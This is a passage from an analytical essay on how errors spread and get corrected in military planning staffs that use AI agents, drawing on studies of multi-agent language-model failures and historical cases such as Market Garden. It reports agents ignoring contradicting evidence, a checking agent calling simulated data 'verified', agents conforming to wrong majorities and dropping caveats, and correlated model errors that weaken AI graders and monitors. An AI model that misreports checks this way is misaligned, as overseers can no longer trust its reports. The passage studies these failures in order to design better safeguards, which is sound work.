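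A later correction leaves headquarters more work to redo and less time to do it. At hour 8, the correction would have reached the divisions during mission analysis, when they had little to redo. At hour 44, the 1st Division would already have issued its order, and the lead brigade would have seven hours before its own order was due.

Pitts describes a similar progression for gaps in battalion plans. They are easy to fix when the commander spots them at the course-of-action briefing, inconvenient at the confirmation brief, awkward at the rehearsal, and harder still in combat. Some are found only in the review afterward.

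In one rehearsal Pitts watched, four companies were to follow the same route to an objective, and a company commander asked who would go first. The battalion's leaders had not thought about it. They improvised an answer and left, and the company commanders stayed behind to resolve several other gaps in the plan among themselves. None of what they agreed reached the battalion's leaders. The same thing happens when a brigade reroutes its tanks around a doubtful bridge without telling its division.

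### If agents draft the plans in minutes

If agents at division and brigade can draft a plan within minutes of receiving a warning order, the brigades could have complete draft orders by hour 5, an hour after the error appeared. By hour 24, the agents might have produced many more versions, annexes and timetables than a human staff could, all relying on the wrong bridge limit. Agents would also redo each one much faster than a human staff would.

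Which effect is larger depends mainly on how long people need to check the results. Suppose a human staff has made six products that rely on the bridge, and each takes three hours to redo and check. The correction then takes 18 hours of work. If agents have instead made 60 such products, and each takes two minutes to redraft and 15 minutes for an officer to read, the correction takes 17 hours, 15 of which are spent reading. A staff that skipped the reading would finish in two hours but could not be sure that the agents had corrected every product.

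A staff could throw away all 60 draft products and request only the six it needs, which would take less than two hours, including reading time. This works only if nobody has acted on the old drafts or copied parts of them elsewhere. The number of drafts therefore matters less than how many have left the headquarters.

Early drafts could also reveal the error sooner. A brigade that sees at hour 5 that its whole plan depends on one bridge has good reason to ask about the bridge at hour 6. A human staff might not see this until the next day. To benefit, a brigade would have to use the first draft to find questions and hold back any orders to its battalions.

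Faster drafting also weakens the case for building on untested products. If agents cut the division's planning time from 16 hours to four and the brigade's from 11 to three, each headquarters could wait for a finished order from above and the brigade could issue its own at hour 31, which is 20 hours earlier than when human staffs plan in sequence. The corps would still need to send an early notice so that units could load vehicles and start reconnaissance, but it could leave out details it hadn't checked. Armies may prefer to use the saved time to attack sooner, which would renew the pressure to release unfinished work.

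Researchers could test some of this at the Army's staff college. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the college's faculty used language models to play the higher headquarters in a large student exercise. In a similar exercise, researchers could put a wrong bridge limit in an early order, correct it at different hours, and count what the student staffs failed to change.

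### Late corrections among AI agents

The closest existing experiment is by Xie and colleagues, who let an error spread through a team of agents with software-development roles and intervened at different points. They counted "polluted rounds" to measure how much erroneous material the agents had produced before the intervention.

| Step of the intervention | Agent's role | Polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
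| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

The count nearly quadrupled between step 2 and step 6. Xie and colleagues call the effect "consensus inertia" and suggest that a team becomes harder to correct as it builds on an error. In their account, the error becomes part of sources, assumptions, code outlines and test criteria that all agree with one another, so a late correction contradicts all of them. A brigade agent that receives "Class 40" at hour 24 would have the same problem, because its timetable, fuel plan and task list would all conflict with the correction.

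The explanation is plausible, but these numbers aren't a test of it. They measure how much bad context had accumulated before anyone stepped in, which would grow with time even if the agents accepted every correction immediately. If each extra step had added one polluted round, the results would have been 1, 3 and 5, but the error accumulated a little more slowly than that. To measure resistance to correction, researchers would have to give the same correction at each step and count how many later outputs still relied on the error.

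If late corrections cause problems only because there is more to redo, fast agents largely solve the problem. But if agents also tend to defend or work around what they have already written, a corps would do better to have them start again from a corrected order than to send them a changed number.

### Too many corrections

A corps worried about stale errors could send out every change as soon as it learned of it. Manufacturers have tried something similar, with poor results. Until 2002, Oerlikon Contraves, a Swiss defense supplier, planned its production at four levels. Dispatchers drew up a rough schedule, a preparation unit adjusted it, the workshops changed it again at the last minute, and "order chasers" pushed urgent orders through. The company met 87 percent of its due dates, but regular orders were repeatedly delayed and a large backlog built up.

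IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* summarizes a study in which three researchers found that frequent rescheduling at the company made delivery times longer and more erratic. Planners who saw the backlog grow then improvised more, which made the schedule even less stable. Informal plans changed all the time, but the company updated its central planning software too rarely to reflect what was happening on the shop floor.

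In 2003, the company gave all planning decisions to a control center with ten experienced planners and told the workshops to follow its plans strictly. The backlog fell from 30,000 working hours to 2,500 in just over two months. The researchers concluded that companies should have fewer planning levels and replan neither too often nor too seldom. But the company also dropped the order chasers and installed new software at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from replanning at a better pace.

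An army can't copy most of this. Divisions and brigades need their own planners because they may lose contact with corps and because they know their own ground. The part about pace is easier to apply. A division that needs three hours to work a change through its plan can't keep up with a corps that sends a new one every two hours. The problem is worse for its brigades, which may still be working from the division's response to one correction when corps sends the next.

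Constant changes also pull planners away from future fights. When the tempo is high, the cells that should be planning days ahead all end up reacting to the current fight. Campbell and Fujinaka call this "collapsed horizons" and consider it the most common way for a division's planning to go wrong.

Agents could shorten the three hours to a few minutes, and a staff could then work many more changes into its plans, but the bridging company would still need six hours to turn around. A sensible corps would therefore send a correction at once if it changes what a unit must do, and save the rest for a scheduled update. The change from Class 100 to Class 40 would go out at once. If a better photograph later raises the estimate to Class 45, that correction can wait for the scheduled update because the tanks still can't cross.

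## When planning together catches an error and when it spreads one

In the 72-hour case, a corps engineer found the bridge error at hour 22 by rereading an old note. If the corps had planned the river crossing together with its divisions and brigades, someone might have found the error on the first morning. The 1st Division's lead brigade has drones, perhaps reconnaissance engineers, and possibly a sergeant who once drove over that bridge. A question from the brigade could have kept the wrong figure out of every order.

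The same meeting could also make the error harder to remove. Everyone looks at one map, and the corps has already drawn the tanks crossing at the highway bridge. The corps planners outrank the others and usually know more about the whole operation, so a brigade planner with a vague doubt may well keep quiet. Everyone then leaves having accepted the wrong figure. Two-way links carry both errors and corrections, so whether planning together helps depends largely on which of the two people and agents pass on more readily.

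### Four conditions for a catch

For joint planning to catch an error in a corps plan, four things have to happen:

1. Someone in the group holds evidence against the claim.
2. That person or agent connects the evidence to the claim.
3. They tell the others.
4. The corps changes the plan for every headquarters that used the claim.

Suppose a brigade drone's photograph of the highway bridge shows thin girders. The analyst is counting enemy vehicles and may not think about the girders. If she does, she may assume that the corps engineers know better. If she reports them anyway, the corps may ask for another photograph and carry on with its crossing plan, or it may change the plan and forget to tell the 2nd Division, whose timetable depends on it.

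If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of catching an error is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 percent. Making one step certain raises this to only 51 percent. If one step has a 10 percent chance, the total can't exceed 10 percent, however likely the others are. More drones and shared maps mainly give more people the evidence, so they may achieve little in an army whose brigades don't speak up.

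### When the higher plan has to change

Research on automated planning helps explain why a brigade often can't correct a corps error by itself. A hierarchical planning program first makes an abstract plan, then fills in the details level by level. The computer scientists Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang studied when this works in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1994). A hierarchy has the "downward refinement property" if, whenever a problem can be solved, every abstract plan for it can be completed at the lower levels. A program that plans in such a hierarchy never has to return to a higher level. Without the property, it may spend a long time on an abstract plan that has no workable details, and must then go back and choose another.

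The lead brigade can't make the corps plan to send tanks over the highway bridge work by adjusting its details. It can change the hour, the order of its vehicles and the approach road, but the bridge is Class 40 and won't carry the tanks. The corps could solve the problem by sending its bridging company, which the brigade doesn't control, to build a crossing nearby.

A looser order is easier to complete. If the corps told the 1st Division to open a tank crossing anywhere within ten kilometers, and gave it the bridging company, the division could switch sites without asking. Besides encouraging initiative, mission orders therefore make changes to the higher plan less frequent, because that plan fixes fewer details.

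Small chances of failure add up when a corps has many subordinates. If each of nine brigades has an independent 95 percent chance of being able to complete its part of a corps plan, there is only a 63 percent chance that all nine can. The corps would have to revise more than one plan in three, and its timetable should allow for that.

A planning program detects that it can't complete a plan by checking each step against a description of the world that its designers assume is correct. A brigade that wrongly believes the bridge is Class 100 will complete its plan on paper without finding the error. Brigades can also hide a failure by working around it without reporting it, for example by rerouting their tanks. Commanders usually praise that flexibility, so a corps that wants to know about workarounds should probably ask brigades to report them.

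### Nine reports based on two observations

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how sensible people can end up ignoring their own evidence. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people decided but not why.

Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be strong or weak, and nine brigades report on it in turn. Each has one private clue, such as a photograph or a remark from a local driver, that is right 70 percent of the time. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a brigade follows its own clue.

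The bridge is weak, but the first two brigades happen to have misleading clues and report "strong". The third brigade's clue points to "weak". It can infer that the first two followed their own clues, so it has two clues for "strong" and one for "weak". Its own clue cancels one of the two, and the other leaves a 70 percent chance that the bridge is strong, so it also reports "strong". The fourth brigade can work out that the third would have reported "strong" whatever its clue was, so the third report adds no information. The fourth therefore faces the same calculation and makes the same choice, as do the remaining five.

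The corps now has nine reports that the bridge is strong. If it treats them as independent, it will put the odds that the bridge is strong at about 2,000 to 1. But only the first two reports contain any evidence, and the right odds are about 5 to 1. About five of the other seven brigades probably have a clue that the bridge is weak.

The difference matters if an engineer inspects the bridge with a method that is right 95 percent of the time and finds it weak. That result favors "weak" by 19 to 1. It should change the corps' mind if the earlier odds that the bridge was sound were 5 to 1, but if they were 2,000 to 1, the corps would conclude that the engineer had made a mistake.

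With these numbers, nine brigades that report in turn have about a 15 percent chance of settling on the wrong answer. If they all wrote down their clues before hearing one another and the corps went with the majority, the corps would be wrong about 10 percent of the time. It would also see how divided the evidence was and could send someone to look.

Real staffs can ask each other for reasons, unlike the brigades in this example. But a corps order can easily start a cascade, because it arrives before the divisions' own findings and often gives conclusions without the evidence for them. The example suggests two easy precautions. Brigades can send the photograph with the conclusion, and in a joint meeting the corps can ask the brigades what they know before showing them its draft.

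### Facts that only one headquarters has

Groups tend to talk about what all their members already know, which limits how much discussion helps. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked small groups to choose among candidates in an imaginary student election. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the facts, but most chose someone else when some of the facts in that candidate's favor were split among the members, even though each group still had all the facts between them. Psychologists call this situation a "hidden profile".

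*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment on group decisions, attributes the incomplete sharing of information to limits on effort and time. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarized in *Consilience* (2026), confirmed the pattern. Groups spent much more of their discussion on common facts than on unique ones, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

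Language models have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency, and one option is a town across a bridge. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, so the agents have to combine them.

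Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30 percent of the time when the facts were split among their members, while single agents with all the facts did so 81 percent of the time. On three of the tasks, human groups with split facts chose correctly 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people with all the facts. For GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

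Li and colleagues then changed how the agents talked on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents talked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of sharing key facts and objections, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent states all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, so they failed mainly at sharing them. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well, with 47 percent correct in a separate test on three tasks.

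The two rounds of sharing are more practical than having every headquarters in a corps recite everything it knows, which would take days. Each agent gives one or two facts that bear on the decision and one reason the leading option could be wrong. A chief of staff could run a planning meeting this way, and a brigade that has to name one problem with the highway bridge is more likely to mention the girders.

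The newest models may need less help. In August 2026, Anthropic reported its own hidden-profile tests with groups of four agents. Groups of its strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85 percent of runs, compared with roughly 17 to 36 percent for groups of most other models.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

Agents can also fail to use evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. A language model read each run in full and traced the error from its origin to the point where the failure became visible. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, then passed through a median of five recorded hops, each a point where the system reused the wrong information. A corps staff could reuse a wrong figure five times before any division saw it,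 so a hop is not the same as a link between headquarters.

In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72 percent, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. This happened in 90 percent of the 29 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that search the web, read files and write code. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent had received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

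An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the wrong information. The system typically tried a different action but still relied on the information that had caused the problem. A corps would do the same if it noticed that its tank columns would be late and rewrote the timetable without checking whether the bridge could carry them.

These figures overstate how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample contains only failed runs and so excludes those in which agents used the evidence and succeeded. Also, no human checked the model's annotations.

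*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by testing what senior agents did with material from below, whatever the outcome. The tests used eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, an agent playing a judge read two lawyers' arguments, one of which misstated a fact that the case record gave correctly. Only 2.9 percent of the rulings repeated the false fact. This is encouraging for errors that a corps agent can check against a document, though the models may have remembered some of these real cases from training.

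But the judges openly corrected the lawyer in only 9 percent of rulings, or 25 percent when their instructions spelled out a judge's duties. In most rulings, they either stated the correct fact without comment or left the point out. If a corps agent handled a division's wrong bridge figure this way, the corps plan would be right, but the division would still have the error.

In another test, agents playing the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote reports from witness evidence. Each key claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a provisional result. When the agents cited these claims, they dropped both limitations 47 percent of the time, and 33 percent of the time when reminded of the chair's duties. Without the reminder, the rate for individual models ranged from 20 to 65 percent. This is the closest available measure of how often agents drop a word like "assumed". It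 is a rough one, since the three people who checked a sample found losses in 14 to 85 percent of cited claims, depending on the checker.

### When agents give in to the group

Even an agent that has the right answer may give it up. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small, older models answer a question and then showed them six answers from simulated peers. Models abandoned a correct answer 16 percent of the time when the peers disagreed among themselves, and 63 percent of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Peers who all gave the correct answer had a much smaller effect, raising the rate at which models fixed a wrong answer from 33 to 52 percent.

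Part of the gap probably exists because the questions a model gets wrong are harder, so it is less likely to recognize the right answer. The peers also gave no reasons, which makes the test more like a cascade than a real discussion. When its peers all agreed on a wrong answer, Gemma 2 abandoned 18 percent of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 abandoned 96 percent, so an army would have to test the model it planned to use.

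In Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people compared the lengths of lines, a single correct ally cut conformity to a wrong majority from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, looked for a similar effect in 12 openly available models, after assigning the models and their simulated peers to groups. When a wrong majority came from the model's own group, the model adopted its answer 16.7 percent of the time. A correct ally from that group barely changed this rate, and a correct ally from the other group raised it to 21.4 percent.

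This could cause problems for agents labeled "1st Division" and "2nd Division". If all of the 1st Division's agents share a mistake, an objection from the 2nd Division could make them slightly more likely to keep it. However, letting models reason before answering removed most of the group effects and halved conformity to an unlabeled wrong majority, from 13.3 to 6.7 percent.

Evidence on whether agents defer to rank is mixed. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of five agents in which the third gave a biased medical recommendation. Adding a note about that agent's experience switched the chain between making no errors and always being wrong. Yet in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents went along with a casual remark from a few people about as often as with an order from senior executives. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models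 deferred more to answers attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other models. If that holds for military agents, they could be more likely to accept a wrong figure signed by a commander than the same figure in an agent's draft.

Rank may affect the corps agent too, making it slower to accept a correction from a brigade if it knows it works for the senior headquarters. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, deferred to others 76 percent of the time as an equal but only 37 percent of the time when told it had high status.

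### Correcting an error or overriding a right answer

Telling subordinate agents to disagree more could catch some errors but introduce others, because the agent that disagrees may be the one that is wrong. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one agent reads another's work. The reader can pass on an error, correct an error, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

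Their method estimates the risk that the reader's finished answer is wrong. It works in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50 percent chance and positive numbers mean a higher one:

log-odds of error = *b* + (1 − *r*) × *d*<sub>right</sub> + *r* × *d*<sub>wrong</sub>

Here *b* is how doubtful the reader's answer looks on its own, and *r* is the estimated chance that the sender was wrong. The two *d* values measure how the exchange changes the reader's risk, one for when the sender was right and one for when it was wrong.

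Suppose a division contradicts the corps about the bridge, and the division's answer taken alone looks equally likely to be right or wrong, so *b* is 0. Say the contradiction adds 2 if the corps was right and subtracts 2 if the corps was wrong. The division's risk of error is then 86 percent if the corps has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and 23 percent if the corps has an 80 percent chance. The same objection is therefore probably a mistake in the first case and a correction in the second.

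In 46 of 54 comparisons on two of the test sets, the method identified wrong final answers better than one that read only the last agent's text. The experiments used very small models, and the study doesn't report how often the three outcomes occurred. The method needs the reader's finished answer, so it can be used to pick out a doubtful division plan for review, but the division can't use it to decide in advance whether to object.

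When a corps and a division disagree, the corps should compare the evidence on both sides. If the division attaches the photograph to its statement that "the bridge is weak," the corps can use it to find out who is right instead of having to decide whom it trusts more.

### The doubts about Operation Market Garden

An Allied failure in the Second World War shows how a plan can go ahead despite well-founded objections. In September 1944, the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery proposed to cross the Rhine in the Netherlands and open a route into Germany. Airborne troops would seize a series of bridges as far north as Arnhem. The British XXX Corps would then drive up a single road, some 60 miles from Eindhoven to Arnhem, to join them.

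Builder, Bankes and Nordin (1999), in *Command Concepts*, a RAND study of six battles, describe several warnings.

| Warning | Who gave it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces might not reach Arnhem in two days | Frederick Browning, commander of the British airborne corps | The plan stood |
| One airlift a day would deliver troops too slowly | Ground commanders | The airborne army's commander sided with the transport command, which feared heavy losses from two |
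| A few Germans could block the road, because tanks couldn't leave its embankments | Dutch advisers | XXX Corps gave the warning little weight |
| German strength in the area was growing | Dutch Resistance | Planners gave this little weight too |

Browning reportedly said that his troops could hold the Arnhem bridge for four days but might be going "a bridge too far", though some historians doubt that he said it. The disagreement about airlifts is better evidence of what planners knew, because they had calculated that delivering everyone at one lift a day would take more than four days, even in perfect weather.

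People had contrary evidence, understood what it meant for the plan, and said so, but the plan didn't change enough to deal with it. Builder and colleagues argue that one assumption made up for all the plan's weaknesses, which was that the Germans were too disorganized to resist. If that was true, a slow airlift and a vulnerable road were acceptable risks, so someone who objected to the airlift could be right about the aircraft and still lose the argument. Montgomery rejected intelligence that German armored units were moving into the Arnhem area, which was direct evidence against the assumption.

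The planners also had only seven days. Transport officers couldn't deliver all the troops quickly, and the area around the Arnhem bridge was too built up for gliders. Under downward refinement, these problems were a good reason to return to the higher-level plan and reconsider it. Instead, the staff completed it with compromises, spreading the landings over several days and putting the British troops down six to eight miles from the bridge they had to capture.

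Soon after the battle began, the troops at Arnhem discovered how strong the Germans were, but their radios barely worked. Miles Dempsey, the army commander responsible for the ground advance, did not learn they were in trouble until the fifth day. Meanwhile, aircraft dropped most of the daily supplies onto German positions. About 10,000 men had landed at Arnhem, and about 2,200 made it back across the river.

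After a plan fails, it is easy to find good warnings against it. The same RAND study praises Douglas MacArthur's 1950 landing at Inchon in Korea, which also depended on surprise and weak resistance. Many senior officers opposed that plan too, but it succeeded. A commander who acted on every doubt would have canceled both operations.

Builder and colleagues argue that the Allies should have used every available source to check the estimate of German resistance, because so much depended on it. They also fault the plan for giving Dempsey no way to learn that it was failing, but they don't blame Montgomery simply for taking a risk. By the same reasoning, if a whole crossing depends on one load limit for the highway bridge, the corps should use a drone flight and an engineer's time to check that limit, even if no one has objected.

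### A team that hasn't seen the plan before

In its paper on division planning, the Army's training program says that when one group of planners hands a plan to another, the receiving team brings "a fresh perspective", asks questions, and sees what the original planners have missed "after days of admiring the same problem". It advises against having one planner follow a plan from cell to cell, which some divisions do to avoid handovers. This is the judgment of experienced observers, not the result of a controlled comparison, but the work on failed agent runs gives it some support. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have reached 74 percent of the errors, more than any other safeguard they considered. They didn't rerun the systems with one, so nobody knows how many of the errors it would have stopped.

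A new team can lose its fresh perspective if it starts by reading the old team's conclusion. Xie, Zhang and colleagues also had agents decide whether to accept scientific papers. One agent read the paper and its reviews and recommended a decision. A second agent read the same material plus the recommendation and made the final decision. In the test where most reviews were vague and favored the wrong decision, the final decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. When instructed to override recommendations based only on counting the reviewers' votes, the second agent still agreed in 891 of 939 cases.

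People can get stuck on a draft too. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team at a US Army War College wargame in July 2025 that asked an AI system for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realized this after about 30 minutes, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The flawed draft delayed the team's corrections, and the team nearly lost the game as a result. This is a single anecdote about an older model, but it shows that people may not give up a plan as soon as they notice a flaw in it.

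The order in which reviewers see the material may therefore matter as much as who they are. A corps could give the new team the engineers' notes, photographs and reports, and show it the draft plan only after the team has written down its own conclusions. This is easier to arrange with agents than with officers, since a staff can start a new agent that has never seen the draft. A different model or a person would still help, because a new copy of the same model may miss the same errors.

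The review can cover just part of the plan. For the highway bridge, the corps could give the original note and the latest photographs to an engineer who knows nothing about the crossing, and ask which vehicles the bridge can carry.

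## What changes when every headquarters uses the same AI model

A corps with three divisions and nine brigades has twelve headquarters below it that read its order, or an order that builds on it. If each has an AI agent look for mistakes, the corps order gets twelve extra checks for little extra effort. These checks are less useful if all twelve agents run the same model that wrote the order, because they will tend to miss the mistakes it missed.

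Agents can also miss the same error because they use the same documents or template, and changing the model doesn't fix either problem. A different model would probably still accept the wrong bridge limit if its only information was the "Class 100" entry in the crossing-site list.

### Twelve readers of one order

Suppose each of twelve readers has a 20 percent chance of catching a given error in the corps order. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all twelve miss it is 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or about 7 percent, so at least one catches it about 93 percent of the time.

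Now suppose half of all errors are invisible to the model, whichever headquarters runs it, and each reader catches any other error with probability 0.4. The average reader still catches 20 percent of errors, but the chance that at least one of the twelve catches a given error is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 50 percent.

With only three readers, the gap is much smaller, at 49 percent for independent readers and 39 percent for those that share a model. Adding readers helps the independent group a great deal, but the group that shares a model cannot rise above 50 percent however many are added.

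An army that tested its agents one at a time would measure 20 percent in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it would have to compare which errors different agents miss. In the shared-model example, the correlation between two readers' misses is 0.25, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

Even that figure doesn't determine how many errors the group catches. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proved that groups with the same individual error rates and the same correlations between pairs can differ in how often every member is wrong. Suppose every reader catches the most obvious 6 percent of errors, and each has a 15 percent chance of catching any other. The average is still 20 percent and the correlation still 0.25, but the group now catches 87 percent of errors. The most useful test would therefore be to plant errors in practice orders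 and count how many get past all twelve agents.

### The same model

A model's training affects both what it writes and which errors it detects when it reads. If the corps agent wrote "delay" instead of "block" because it treats the two words as near synonyms, a division agent on the same model may miss the error.

Models seem prone to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answer than one from another model. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents that wrote engineering software and tested it themselves. In 71 failed cases, or 28.5 percent, the agent's reference calculations contained the same error or unchecked assumption as its program. In one, the model Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the same misreading to work out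 the expected test results.

The closest comparison between copies of one model and different models comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 when two estimates came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models, which is lower but still far from independent.

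### Whether different developers' models fail differently

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This measure is useful for headquarters because two different wrong answers would at least show that something needed checking.

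| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An army that buys models from two companies therefore can't be sure the models are very different.

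*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend in 130 models: the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. It used a similarity score that removes the agreement two models would reach by chance, given how accurate they are.

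Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. A division agent could likewise overrate an order written by a similar model at corps.

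Most of those models are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) suggests that the problem remains. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would all be marked wrong on those cases.

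To express the loss of information, Hossain and colleagues use the formula

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, the three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Twelve readers with the same correlation would be worth only 1.7. The formula describes how much is gained by averaging their judgments, so it doesn't give the chance that at least one reader catches an error.

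Among these strong models, the correlation was about the same whether or not the models shared a developer. It averaged 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a strong model and a small, openly available one was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Models across a whole market can fail on the same problems. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, all 67 would have been expected to fail on about 2 percent.

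### The same documents

If all twelve agents look up the highway bridge in the same database, an error there can mislead any of them, whatever model they run. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models that answered questions with the help of retrieved documents. Without documents, the models answered between 42 and 87 percent of the questions correctly. With clean documents, all five answered at least 98.6 percent correctly. But when the meaning of the documents was corrupted, the models got 25 to 72 percent of the questions they could answer correctly from clean documents wrong. A model's score without documents did not predict how often corrupted ones misled it.

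In *IRB* (2026), models that could answer correctly without the retrieved text often still did so when that text was wrong. That won't help with the highway bridge, because few models will have learned its load class in training.

Giving agents different documents can help even if they all run the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why a model can find errors in its own work. A checking agent can concentrate on one claim, compare earlier attempts, or look up a source the writing agent never opened. A brigade agent with the engineers' original note has a good chance of noticing that nobody inspected the bridge, even though it runs the same model as the agent that left this out.

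Two databases that agree don't always provide independent evidence. If both took the bridge's load class from the same civilian road records, any error in those records will appear in both.

### The same template

A shared template might be a standard set of instructions for agents or a blank form for them to fill in. Rewording the instructions seems to make agents only slightly more independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, using three styles of instruction, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. They grouped the programs in fives, took a majority vote in each group, and measured the improvement from voting as a share of what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

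| What the five programs had in common | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Same model | 24% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same style of instruction | 42% |
| Different styles of instruction | 44% |

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a different combination of model and instructions, to assess product data. It also found that new instructions added less than a new family of models did. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

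Shared instructions can still link errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that one model's mistakes on different questions became related when all the questions came with the same worked examples. In the study of rough estimates, differences between versions of the instructions accounted for up to 11 percent of the variation in some models' errors.

A template that leaves out necessary information is a bigger danger for a headquarters, but none of these experiments tested one. The crossing-site list, for example, gives a number for the highway bridge without its source. If the twelve agents' common checklist covers times and boundaries but not sources, they can all follow it perfectly without asking where that number came from. Adding a column for sources and a question about them is much cheaper than buying a second model. A corps could also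 give its brigades different checklists, so that one brigade checks sources while another checks timing.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had a similar problem long before language models. In "N-version programming", several teams each write their own version of a program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

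In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million simulated cases.

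The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot a possible arrangement when writing a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so distance and different teachers hadn't prevented them.

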